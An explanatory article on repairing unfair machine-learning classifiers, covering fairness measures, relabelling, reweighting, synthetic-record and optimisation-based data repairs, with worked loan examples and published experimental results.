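# Repairing Unfair Classifiers: Changing the Training Data or the Decision Tree, and How Repair Time Grows with Dataset Size

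## What it means to repair an unfair classifier

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to pick out loan applications worth approving, employers use them to screen job applicants, and American courts use one called COMPAS to rate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Most classifiers come from machine learning, in which a training algorithm works out the rules from a table of past cases. If the people who decided those cases favoured men over women, or one race over another, the classifier will usually do the same.

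Repairing an unfair classifier means changing it until its decisions meet a stated fairness threshold. One way is to change the training data and retrain the model. The other is to edit the trained model itself, which is easiest for a decision tree or random forest because a person can read the rules in a tree and change them one at a time.

### Records, trees and forests

Each row in the table of past cases is a training record. It contains a person's attributes, such as age, income and education, and a label for the outcome. The label may be a decision (the bank approved the loan) or a later event (the borrower repaid it). Characteristics on which decisions should not discriminate, such as sex and race, are called protected attributes, and their values define the protected groups.

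A decision tree is a branching chart of conditions. An applicant starts at the top, follows a branch at each condition, and ends at a leaf, which hola decision. The conditions along the way make up the leaf's path. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a path from a loan tree: if the applicant is female, over 50 and highly educated, approve. Every applicant follows exactly one path, so switching the decision at a leaf changes the outcome for all the applicants who reach it and no others. The trees that Zhang and colleagues trained on samples of 5,000 to 45,000 census records had between 577 and 5,521 paths.

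A random forest is a set of decision trees that decides by majority vote. Editing a forest is harder than editing a single tree, because changing the decision at one leaf may not change the result of the vote. If 18 out of 30 trees approve an applicant, three of those 18 have to switch before approval loses its majority.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau that wants to match candidates to jobs automatically. The bureau labels a past match as successful if the company hired the candidate, but for senior posts the companies had systematically favoured white men. Training selects for rules that agree with the labels, so a classifier that fits these records well also reproduces the favouritism.

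Deleting the column for sex or race before training may not make a classifier fair, because other attributes often carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015) describes the standard legal example, redlining, in which a lender that refuses loans by ZIP code can shut out a racial group without recording anyone's race.

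Kamiran and Calders found that deleting the protected attribute did little to narrow the gap between groups' approval rates (the share of each group that gets the favourable outcome) on three of four datasets. They trained decision trees on each dataset with and without the attribute. On American census data, the gap was 16.48 percentage points with sex included and 16.65 without it. The gap fell from 11.09 to 9.32 points on German credit data and from 40.14 to 38.07 on American crime data. It fell substantially only on Dutch census data, from 34.91 points to 17.92.

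More recent experiments by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, help to explain the variation. They tested how well the other attributes in a dataset predict the protected one, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for sex in the American census data and 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data. They then biased the census training labels by relabelling some high-earning women as low earners, and trained a classifier that had no access to sex. Before any relabelling, the share of high earners that the classifier identified in untouched test data was 0.08 lower for women than for men. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened that gap to 0.21, and relabelling all of them widened it to 0.55. The same treatment produced no significant change on the COMPAS data, where race is harder to infer.

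Missing records did less damage than wrong labels. When Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women from the census training data, the gap stayed almost unchanged at 0.09. They had to remove every woman to bring it to 0.21, the same gap that mislabelling one in five high-earning women produced. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) treats it as well documented that removing sensitive variables does not necessarily prevent discriminatory outcomes.

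### Measuring the unfairness

Take a bank whose classifier has handled 1,000 loan applications.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 240 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and A for the protected attribute. Statistical parity is the requirement that approval rates be equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

Two measures are commonly used to express how far a classifier is from equal rates for the two groups. Kamiran and Calders subtract one rate from the other, which for the bank gives 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. Zhang and colleagues divide, which gives 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, and in their worked example they require a ratio above 0.8, the figure used in the "80% rule" in the legal literature. The two measures can rank cases differently. In the American census data, the difference between men and women is 0.19, about the same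 as the bank's, but the ratio is 0.36, which is much worse.

Statistical parity takes no account of who deserves approval. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy it by approving qualified men and unqualified women in equal proportions. They also point out that if one group really does repay more often, parity forbids even a perfect prediction of repayment. Their alternative brings in the true outcome Y, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. Equal opportunity is the requirement that true positive rates match, so that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

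P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for Y = 0, so that false positive rates match as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man), for y = 0 and y = 1

The bank's approvals could meet this stricter-looking test. Suppose that 360 of the men and 80 of the women would repay, and that the classifier approves 216 of those men and 48 of those women. The true positive rate is then 0.60 in both groups. Suppose it also approves 24 of the 240 men and 32 of the 320 women who would default, so that the false positive rate is 0.10 in both groups. The classifier still approves 240 men and 80 women in total, so its ratio is still 0.5, yet it satisfies equalized odds exactly.

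*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that a classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR) = 0. Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' true repayment rates, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, which are the same for both groups under equalized odds. When the repayment rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both requirements only if it approves good and bad risks equally often, which makes it no better than chance.

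The choice between equalized odds and statistical parity depends largely on whether one trusts the labels. Bargh and colleagues note that a record of who repaid a loan may be free of discrimination, while a record of whom a company hired may well not be. If the labels are themselves biased decisions, equalized odds treats them as correct and requires only that the classifier reproduce them equally well for both groups. Statistical parity doesn't use labels, so it is the more natural target when past decisions are biased.

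### Where to intervene

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) compared 13 methods in *Through the Data Management Lens* and sorted them by the stage at which they act. Changing the data before training works with any kind of classifier, but often comes without a guarantee of fairness because there are no predictions to check yet. Building a fairness condition into training can provide a guarantee, but requires rewriting the training algorithm. Adjusting the outputs afterwards, for instance by setting a different score threshold for each group, needs no retraining. In their tests, this reduced accuracy by 2 to 5% more on average than the other approaches aimed at the same fairness measures.

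Adjusting outputs by group also requires the bank to know each applicant's sex or race when it decides. Kamiran and Calders rule this out for their own methods, partly because a classifier's owner may be legally accountable for using that information. Their classifiers use the protected attribute only during training.

Editing a trained tree fits this scheme only loosely. Like an output adjustment, it happens after training, but the person editing the tree can see the conditions on every path and so can choose which kinds of applicant get a different decision. An output adjustment like the one Hardt and colleagues propose uses only the classifier's score or decision and the protected attribute.

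### Why repair a model instead of replacing it

Repairing the bank's classifier differs from training a fair one from scratch because the old classifier remains the point of reference. Zhang and colleagues define an optimal repair as one that meets the fairness limit while changing the outcome for the smallest possible share of people. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) has a similar aim and derives guarantees on the trade-off between fairness and the number of changed predictions.

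An owner has practical reasons to want this, since customers and staff have come to rely on the existing decisions, and auditors who have already checked a tree need to recheck only the paths that changed. Zhang and colleagues add that the changes can help an organisation see where its past decisions were skewed. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that many models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different attributes, so a replacement model could match the old one's accuracy and still reverse many individual decisions.

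All this assumes that the old classifier is worth keeping. A repair that stays close to a poor model keeps most of its mistakes, including those that have nothing to do with sex or race.

### What repair costs

The first drawback of a repair is decision change, the share of people whose outcome differs between the original and the repaired classifier. Suppose the bank wants a ratio of 0.8. It can approve 48 more women, which raises their approval rate to 128/400 = 0.32 and changes 4.8% of decisions. If it has no more money to lend, it can reach the same ratio by turning down 90 of the men it had approved, which changes 9% of decisions.

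Similar approval rates can hide changes in individual decisions. Zhang and colleagues imagine a lender that stops lending to highly educated men and starts lending to men with a medium education. The approval rate for men may hardly change, even though everyone in both groups gets a different decision.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier agrees with the label, and repair usually lowers it. For a classifier that starts out in perfect agreement, Kamiran and Calders prove that the smallest possible loss of accuracy equals the reduction in the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. Closing the gap completely would lower the bank's accuracy by 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08, or eight percentage points, because the bank would have to approve 80 more women against their labels. But if those labels record biased refusals, some of the apparent errors are corrections.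 Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is then debatable. A reported loss of accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing where the labels came from.

Then there is repair time, the computing time needed to get from the unfair classifier to the repaired one, including any retraining. It depends on the method, the machine and the amount of data. Four datasets come up repeatedly in the experiments:

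- German Credit has 1,000 records of people applying for bank credit, labelled as good or bad risks. Islam and colleagues give the share of good risks as 71% for men and 65% for women.
- Adult has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. It is the American census data of the experiments above, and its labels are incomes and not anybody's decisions, which is one of its weaknesses as a test.
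- COMPAS has 7,214 records of defendants arrested in 2013 and 2014. Within two years 51% of the African-American defendants reoffended, against 39% of the others.
- New York Stop-Question-Frisk has about 72,500 records of people whom the city's police stopped in the street.

A large lender may hold millions of records, so a time measured on one of these datasets says little until one knows how it grows. The growth exponent is the number k for which running time rises roughly as the k-th power of dataset size, T ≈ c·nᵏ, with c a constant that depends on the method and the machine. Two measurements are enough for an estimate:

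k = log(T₂ / T₁) / log(n₂ / n₁)

Suppose a repair takes 20 seconds on 10,000 records. If it takes 80 seconds on 40,000 records, four times the data takes four times as long, so k is 1 (linear growth). If it takes 320 seconds, the larger dataset takes sixteen times as long, so k is 2 (quadratic growth). At a million records, the linear method would need about 33 minutes and the quadratic method more than two days. These projections are rough because fixed start-up time makes growth look slower than it is on small datasets, and a method that runs out of memory can slow down abruptly at a size nobody has tested.

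## Relabelling, reweighting or adding training records, then retraining

The simplest repairs change the training records and then rerun the same training algorithm, so they suit almost any kind of classifier. Kamiran and Calders developed three of these methods, which researchers still use as a standard of comparison. All three aim for equal approval rates in the training data. They also hold the overall approval rate constant, on the assumption that a bank has limited money to lend.

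Suppose the bank's training records show the same pattern as its classifier's decisions, with 240 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women approved, for a total of 320 approvals in 1,000 records.

### Massaging

Massaging changes labels in pairs. For every rejected woman whose label becomes "approved", an approved man's label becomes "rejected". Each swap raises the women's rate by 1/400 and lowers the men's by 1/600, so the number of swaps that closes the gap is

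M = gap × (women × men) / total = 0.20 × (400 × 600) / 1,000 = 48

After 48 swaps, 128 of the 400 women and 192 of the 600 men carry an approval, and both rates are 0.32.

To choose the 48 pairs, Kamiran and Calders first train a preliminary model, the ranker, which estimates each record's probability of approval. They then relabel the rejected women with the highest scores and the approved men with the lowest. These people are closest to the boundary between approval and rejection, so changing their labels should reduce accuracy the least. The paper illustrates this with ten job applicants, where four of five men and two of five women were successful. The ranker scores the three rejected women at 40%, 2% and 2%, and the four successful men at 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. The woman at 40% and the man at 69% exchange labels, leaving three successful applicants in each group.

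The bank's 48 swaps change 96 labels, or 9.6% of its records. Approving 80 more women would have closed the gap by changing only 80 labels, but the bank would then have had to fund 400 approvals instead of 320.

Massaging stops as soon as the two rates are equal, even if some similar people still have different labels. Kamiran and Calders contrast it with a method by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), which keeps relabelling until the labels are consistent. Kamiran and Calders think a court would probably prefer the dataset produced by the 2011 method, but they consider it unclear whether a classifier trained on it would be fair.

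### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every label alone and makes some records count for more than others. The weight of a record depends only on the person's sex s and label y:

w(s, y) = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this sex and label if sex and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Approved women make up 8% of the bank's records. If sex and approval were unrelated, they would make up 0.4 × 0.32 = 12.8%, so each approved woman gets a weight of 12.8 / 8 = 1.6.

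| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 240 | 0.8 | 192 |
| Rejected men | 360 | 1.133 | 408 |
| Approved women | 80 | 1.6 | 128 |
| Rejected women | 320 | 0.85 | 272 |

The weighted totals match the numbers that massaging produces, and again both approval rates are 0.32.

A decision tree algorithm can use the weights directly because it works by counting records. For example, if ten approved and twelve rejected women reach a leaf, an unweighted count makes the leaf's decision "reject". With the weights, the approvals add up to 16 and the rejections to 10.2, so the decision becomes "approve".

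### Preferential sampling

Some training algorithms cannot use weights. If a bank gave one of them reweighted data, the algorithm would produce the original classifier again, with the same gap. For these algorithms, Kamiran and Calders duplicate and delete records according to the weights, so that the dataset itself contains 128 approved women, 272 rejected women, 192 approved men and 408 rejected men.

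Uniform sampling, the plain version, chooses the records to copy and delete at random within each group. Preferential sampling again uses a ranker, and chooses records near the decision boundary. The bank would copy the 48 approved women with the lowest scores and the 48 rejected men with the highest. It would delete the 48 rejected women with the highest scores and the 48 approved men with the lowest. These 96 deleted records belong to the same people that massaging would relabel.

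### Results on untouched records

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods in 2011 on several kinds of classifier. They altered only the training records and measured accuracy and the approval gap on separate, unaltered records. On Adult, preferential sampling lowered the decision tree's gap from 16.48 percentage points to 3.32 and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the majority label of the seven most similar training records, the gap fell from 17.93 points to 0.11.

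These are large improvements on deleting the sex column, which left the tree's gap unchanged. Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, ahead of reweighing and uniform sampling, which don't single out borderline cases. Results were similar on the Dutch census data and the American crime data, where initial gaps of around 40 points shrank considerably with a small loss of accuracy.

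### Adding synthetic records

Because copying records adds no new information and deleting them loses some, another approach is to generate plausible new records for groups that have too few. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, blamed unfair classifiers on unbalanced groups and unfair labels in the training data, and built Fair-SMOTE to correct both.

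The name comes from SMOTE, a widely used method from 2002 that evens up the two labels by creating records with the rarer one. It makes each new record by blending an existing record with one of its nearest neighbours. SMOTE doesn't account for sex or race, and it can make a classifier less fair. The bank has 360 more rejections than approvals. If the bank added 360 synthetic approvals in the existing proportions, 270 of them would be men. Approval rates in the data would become 0.59 for men and 0.35 for women, and the gap would grow from 0.20 to 0.24. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same effect on Adult with logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted attributes to get a probability. SMOTE widened the gap between men and women from 0.21 to 0.33, and three other standard balancing methods widened it to between 0.35 and 0.37.

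Fair-SMOTE balances sex and label together. It divides the records into four groups (approved men, rejected men, approved women and rejected women) and enlarges the smaller ones until all four are the size of the largest. The bank ends up with 360 records in each group after adding 280 approved women, 120 approved men and 40 rejected women. To make a new record, the program picks a random record from the group and finds its two nearest neighbours there. It then fills in each column with a value taken or extrapolated from those three records, so that the new record resembles real ones.

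A second step is meant to remove biased labels. The program trains a logistic regression model on the balanced data, switches each person's sex, and deletes every record for which the prediction changes. In the original datasets, between 3% and 19% of records failed this test. Chakraborty and colleagues treat the failures as biased labels, but that is a generous reading, because the test compares two predictions and doesn't use the label. It identifies people for whom the model relies directly on sex. A woman whom the bank turned down unfairly would pass the test if the model rejected her because of her occupation.

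The results on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, depended a good deal on the type of classifier:

| Classifier | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a model can now be made fairer without performing worse. They base this on recall (the true positive rate) and on a score that combines recall with precision. With logistic regression, recall on Adult rose from 0.42 to 0.71. But the false positive rate also rose, from 0.07 to 0.25, and accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points on every dataset they tried. The change in group sizes probably explains much of this. High earners make up 24% of Adult but half of the balanced data, so the retrained model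 predicts high incomes far more often, both correctly and incorrectly. A bank that used such a model to approve loans would have to adjust it to stay within a fixed lending budget.

Fair-SMOTE can also handle two protected attributes at once, a problem Kamiran and Calders had left open. With sex and race, it has eight groups to equalise. On Adult, the gap for sex fell from 0.21 to 0.09 and the gap for race from 0.16 to 0.08. Both gaps remained somewhat wider than when it handled each attribute alone.

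Variants soon followed. *Fair-SSL* (2021) handles data where only a few records have labels by guessing the missing labels and then applying Fair-SMOTE. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) balances both the labels and the protected groups with a modified SMOTE. For part of the process, this version looks for neighbours among all records with the rarer label, regardless of group.

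Collecting more real records instead of inventing them does not guarantee a fairer classifier either. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) examines cases in which a more representative dataset did not produce a fairer classifier. *On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (2025) distinguishes between having too few records overall and having too few from one group, two problems that often go by the same name.

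### How large each group should be

Fair-SMOTE and preferential sampling differ both in how many records each group ends up with and in which records they start from. Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, tested the two choices separately. They compared three rules for group size, which would give the bank these training sets:

| Rule | Approved men | Rejected men | Approved women | Rejected women | Approval rate for both sexes |
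|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the total (Kamiran and Calders) | 192 | 408 | 128 | 272 | 0.32 |
| Add approved women only | 240 | 360 | 213 | 320 | 0.40 |
| Make all groups equal (Fair-SMOTE) | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 | 0.50 |

They combined each rule with three ways of choosing the parents of new records: at random; nearest the boundary first; or at random, with a higher probability for records near the boundary. In all nine combinations they used Fair-SMOTE's procedure to generate the records. They ran the combinations on ten datasets with five types of classifier, repeating each run with 50 random seeds.

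Their results for race on Adult, with logistic regression, show how little equal rates in the data can settle. Before repair, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group was 0.41 times that of the favoured group. After repair the ratios were:

| Rule | Random parents | Nearest the boundary | Weighted towards the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the total | 0.73 | 1.21 | 2.46 |
| Add approved members of the disadvantaged group only | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
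| Make all groups equal | 0.79 | 0.76 | 2.23 |

Every rule is meant to equalize approval rates in the training data, but after retraining, the ratio of the disadvantaged group's approval rate to the other group's ranged from 0.73 to 2.46. At 2.46, the originally disadvantaged group is approved about two and a half times as often as the other, so the unfairness has reversed. Adding records only for approved members of the disadvantaged group gave the most consistent results and left accuracy unchanged at 0.82.

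Here too, an auditor's conclusion would depend on the measure. With equal groups and random parents, as in Fair-SMOTE, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates rose from 0.41 to 0.79, but the difference between the rates fell only from 0.09 to 0.08. The retrained model approved far more people in both groups, so a similar difference was a much smaller proportion of the rates.

Across all the datasets, the method that keeps the total and starts from the records nearest the boundary did best on the ratio, coming first in 9 of 15 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. But on a measure of equalized odds it ranked seventh of ten (counting the unrepaired classifier), and the method using random parents did best. Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues conclude that no method is best on everything, and they recommend the approved-members-only rule to anyone who needs both fairness and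 accuracy.

### Generating a whole new dataset

Some recent methods replace the training data altogether. *TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to generate a synthetic dataset one column at a time. The first column is a random sample of real values. For each later column, the program trains a tree on the real data to predict that column from the earlier ones, and records the mix of values at each leaf. It then runs each partial synthetic record through the tree and draws the next value from the leaf it reaches. The program generates sex after all the other attributes, and the label last.

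The fairness correction touches only the label. The program works out how much the approval gap and the accuracy of the final tree would change if each leaf's decision were the opposite. It picks leaves that reduce the gap most for the accuracy they cost, until the predicted gap is zero. This selection step comes from an older method for flipping leaves in a finished tree. Panagiotou and colleagues soften it by shifting the leaf's probabilities and leaving the final label to chance. If p is the share of approvals at a selected leaf, the new share is

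p′ = p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At a leaf with 80% approvals, λ = 0.3 lowers the share to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. With λ = 1 the two shares change places and 20% of the synthetic people at that leaf get an approval.

Panagiotou and colleagues set λ = 1 and, for each of six datasets, trained a classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on real ones. The gap fell by 48% on average. It fell from 0.178 to 0.078 on Adult and from 0.188 to 0.062 on the Dutch census. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the classifier ranks people, fell by less than 2% on average. Generating 10,000 records with ten attributes took about one second on an ordinary processor.

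So about half the gap remained, although the procedure aims to remove all of it. One likely reason is that the program chooses which leaves to flip as if everyone at a leaf got the majority decision, but then draws individual labels at random. In the calculation, flipping a leaf with 55% approvals changes everyone there from approved to rejected, but the share of approvals actually falls only to 45%.

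Five rival methods did better on some datasets and much worse on others. A commercial generator, TabularARGN, reached a smaller gap on three of the six but still left a gap of 0.144 on the Dutch census. A SMOTE-based method widened the gap on three, including Adult, where it rose to 0.225. Several of the rivals also generated impossible records, such as men whose relationship to the head of the household was "wife". TabFairGDT avoids this because it generates the sex column after the relationship column and applies no fairness correction to either.

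### Retraining on cases of unequal treatment

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) describes Aequitas, a program that searches for imaginary applicants who would get a different decision if their sex alone changed, and adds some of them to the training data.

The search has two stages. The program first draws random combinations of attribute values and runs the classifier on each one, once as a man and once as a woman. Whenever the decisions differ, it changes one of the other attributes a single step up or down and tests again. This works because most classifiers treat near-identical people alike, so one case of unequal treatment usually has others close by. In the most effective version, the program more often tries the attributes and directions that have already turned up cases. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, credits Aequitas as the first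 tool to combine a broad search with a local one. Some later tools do the first stage more systematically, by working through the paths of a decision tree.

The program retrains in rounds, each time adding a random selection of the cases it has found. The selection equals 1–2% of the training set at first, then 2–4%, then 4–8%. After each round, the program uses large random samples to estimate the share of all possible inputs for which changing sex alone changes the decision. When a round fails to lower that share, the program stops and keeps the best model so far. Adding every case at once would probably backfire, because the invented applicants would far outnumber the real ones.

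The new cases need labels. Udeshi and colleagues don't settle how to assign them, but suggest a majority vote among several classifiers. This would be risky for the bank, since classifiers trained on the same biased records could well vote the same way.

In tests on six classifiers trained on about 32,000 census records, the directed search found up to 20 times as many cases of unequal treatment as random testing. Retraining then cut the share of inputs treated unequally by 43.2% on average and by 94.36% at best. The random forest improved much less, with its share falling from 8.84% to 6.68%.

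These percentages are a poor guide to approval rates. They cover all possible combinations of attribute values, including many that describe no real person. A classifier with no access to sex would score zero, because changing an applicant's sex could not affect its decision. Kamiran and Calders's decision tree without the sex column would therefore have scored zero, even though its approval gap remained. Aequitas addresses direct use of the protected attribute, so a bank whose classifier discriminates through occupation or marital status needs a different repair.

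### Why equal data can produce unequal decisions

Equal approval rates in the training data do not guarantee equal approval rates in the retrained model, because a classifier turns proportions into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the bank has massaged its data so that 192 of 600 men and 128 of 400 women are labelled as approved, and that men and women mostly reach different leaves. Of the men's approvals, 180 belong to a group of 200 men with high incomes, while the women's are spread evenly, at about 32% in every leaf. A tree that follows the majority at each leaf will approve the 200 men and none of the women. Retraining can also produce a tree that favours women, if the added or relabelled approvals are just enough to create a majority in several large leaves at once.

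The outcome also depends on how sensitive the training algorithm is to small changes in the data. Kamiran and Calders tested this with massaging and a nearest-neighbour classifier, varying the number of neighbours that vote from 1 to 19. Accuracy rose with the number of neighbours. The remaining gap also rose, because a handful of changed labels is less likely to alter a decision when more neighbours vote. They recommend a sensitive algorithm, such as a decision tree, when low discrimination is the priority, and a stable one when accuracy is. The owner has to retrain, measure the gap on fresh records and adjust the data again if the gap is still too wide.

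A gap of zero may not be the right target. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a car insurer that turns down more men because more men have had several accidents. They regard that difference as acceptable, but massaging, reweighing and preferential sampling would remove it along with the rest of the gap. They leave for future work a version that keeps explainable differences.

These methods are also hard to assess for an owner who wants to keep most of the old classifier's decisions, because the experiments report accuracy but not how many decisions changed. Retraining builds a new tree from the top down, and altering a few dozen records can be enough to change an early condition and every path below it. Many decisions can therefore change even when accuracy falls only slightly.

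## Choosing changes to the data by optimisation

Massaging and reweighing alter records by fixed procedures, while other methods treat the choice of changes as an optimisation problem. The designer picks a fairness condition and a measure of how much the data has changed, and a program searches for the smallest change that meets the condition. Designers hope that a classifier retrained on barely altered data will behave much like the old one.

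### Moving attribute values towards a common distribution

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, leave the labels alone and change the attributes. If the men in the bank's records earn more than the women, a classifier can use income as a stand-in for sex. Quantile repair replaces each income with a value that depends only on the person's rank among people of the same sex. Take five men and five women, with incomes in thousands of dollars:

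| Rank | Men, original | Women, original | Men, half repaired | Women, half repaired | Both, fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 42 | 30 | 39 | 33 | 36 |
| 3 | 56 | 40 | 52 | 44 | 48 |
| 4 | 64 | 48 | 60 | 52 | 56 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 75 |

The target at each rank is the median of the groups' values, which for two groups is the midpoint. Repair keeps the order of incomes within each sex. If the bank approves everyone with an income of at least 50, it approves three men and one woman on the original data, and two men and two women after full repair.

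Write F(v) for the share of a person's group with a value of v or less, and Q(u) for the target value at rank u. The repaired value is

v′ = (1 − λ)v + λQ(F(v))

where λ sets the amount of repair, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). At λ = 0.5 the bank approves three men and two women, so the ratio of approval rates is 0.67, up from 0.33.

Feldman and colleagues minimise the earthmover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. For a single attribute and groups of equal size, it is the average difference between people of equal rank, which is 16.8 in this example. They prove that the median target has the smallest total distance to the groups. With two groups, other targets can match that total (raising all the women to the men's incomes also gives a total of 16.8), but the midpoint divides the change evenly between the groups. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) treats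 the same idea more generally, as moving every group to a kind of average distribution called a Wasserstein barycentre.

The computation is mostly sorting each attribute within each group, so its size depends on the numbers of records and attributes. It does not compare pairs of records.

Full repair also comes with a guarantee that covers every classifier the bank might train. Suppose a classifier approves 20% of women and breaks the 80% rule by approving more than 25% of men. Guessing "man" for each approval and "woman" for each rejection would then be wrong for 20% of women and fewer than 75% of men, an average error below 47.5%. So if no program can guess sex from the repaired attributes with an average error below 47.5%, no classifier that approves 20% of women can break the rule. In general the threshold is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the women's approval rate.

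This guarantee is weaker in practice because the method repairs each attribute separately. If income and savings rise together among men but not among women, the combination can still reveal sex even after each column has the same distribution for both. Quantile repair also needs ordered values, and Feldman and colleagues removed unordered categories before their tests.

They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. On Adult, full repair for sex lowered it from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with people split into younger and older at age 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Repairing Adult for sex and race together lowered balanced accuracy by about as much as the larger of the two drops from repairing for each alone.

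A classifier trained on repaired incomes needs repaired incomes as input, so the bank would have to transform each new applicant's data too. The bank would need to know the applicant's sex to do this, a requirement that Kamiran and Calders rule out for their own methods.

### Randomly altering records within limits

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, change attributes and labels together. Their program produces a table of probabilities. For each combination of protected group d, other attributes x and label y, the table gives the chance of turning such a record into each possible new combination of attributes and label. The program chooses the probabilities to

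- minimise the difference between the old and new distributions of attributes and labels,
- keep the ratio of any two groups' rates for each label within ε of 1, and
- keep the expected distortion of each kind of record below a limit c.

The user defines distortion by assigning a penalty to each change, with very high penalties for changes that should almost never happen. Without the third condition, which limits distortion, the program could replace every record with a random draw from the whole population. The overall distribution would stay the same and the groups would match perfectly, but each record would be unrelated to the person it came from.

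With suitable difference measures, the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution rather than a merely local one. The number of unknowns depends on the number of attribute combinations and hardly at all on the number of records. One COMPAS experiment used three age bands, two degrees of charge, three bands of prior offences and four groups by race and sex. It had 144 kinds of original record and 36 possible results for each, which gave 5,184 probabilities to find. Adding an attribute with ten values would multiply this number by 100. More combinations also require more data, because the error in the guarantees on new records is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of combinations to records.

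That experiment appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017). With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the share of people recorded as reoffending changed as follows:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

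The highest rate is now 1.1 times the lowest, which is the limit. Calmon and colleagues had set a prohibitive penalty for changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", so nearly all the changes were to the men's records. Erasing reoffences is easier to defend if the records reflect biased policing than if they are accurate. When the researchers tightened the distortion limit to 0.25, the program found no solution for ε below about 0.2.

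Classifiers retrained on the altered data came close to the chosen fairness limits but did not quite meet them. On COMPAS, the method reduced the area under the ROC curve more than a rival method that learns a new representation of each person. On Adult, deleting sex alone narrowed the gap substantially, unlike in Kamiran and Calders's experiments. This is probably because Calmon and colleagues kept only age and education as the other attributes, which left few stand-ins for sex.

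As with quantile repair, the bank must transform new applicants' data, but here the transformation is random. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out that randomised methods are a practical problem in lending because a rejected applicant could get a different result by applying again. If the law bars the classifier from using sex, the guarantee needs an extra condition that makes the optimisation problem non-convex.

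### Copying and deleting the right records

*FairWASP* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) leaves every attribute and label unchanged and chooses only how many copies of each record to train on. Reweighing gives all the bank's approved women the same weight of 1.6, whereas FairWASP gives each record its own whole-number weight. A weight of 0 deletes the record and a weight of 2 duplicates it, and the weights add up to n, the original number of records.

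The fairness condition keeps each group's label rates within a factor of 1 + ε of the rates in the original data as a whole. For the bank, with ε = 0.05, the approval rate for each sex must lie between 30.5% and 33.6%. The objective is again the Wasserstein distance, this time between whole records. Each record starts with a weight of one, and moving that weight to another record adds the distance between the two records to the objective. If a rejected woman closely resembles an approved woman, deleting the first record and duplicating the second adds little to the objective.

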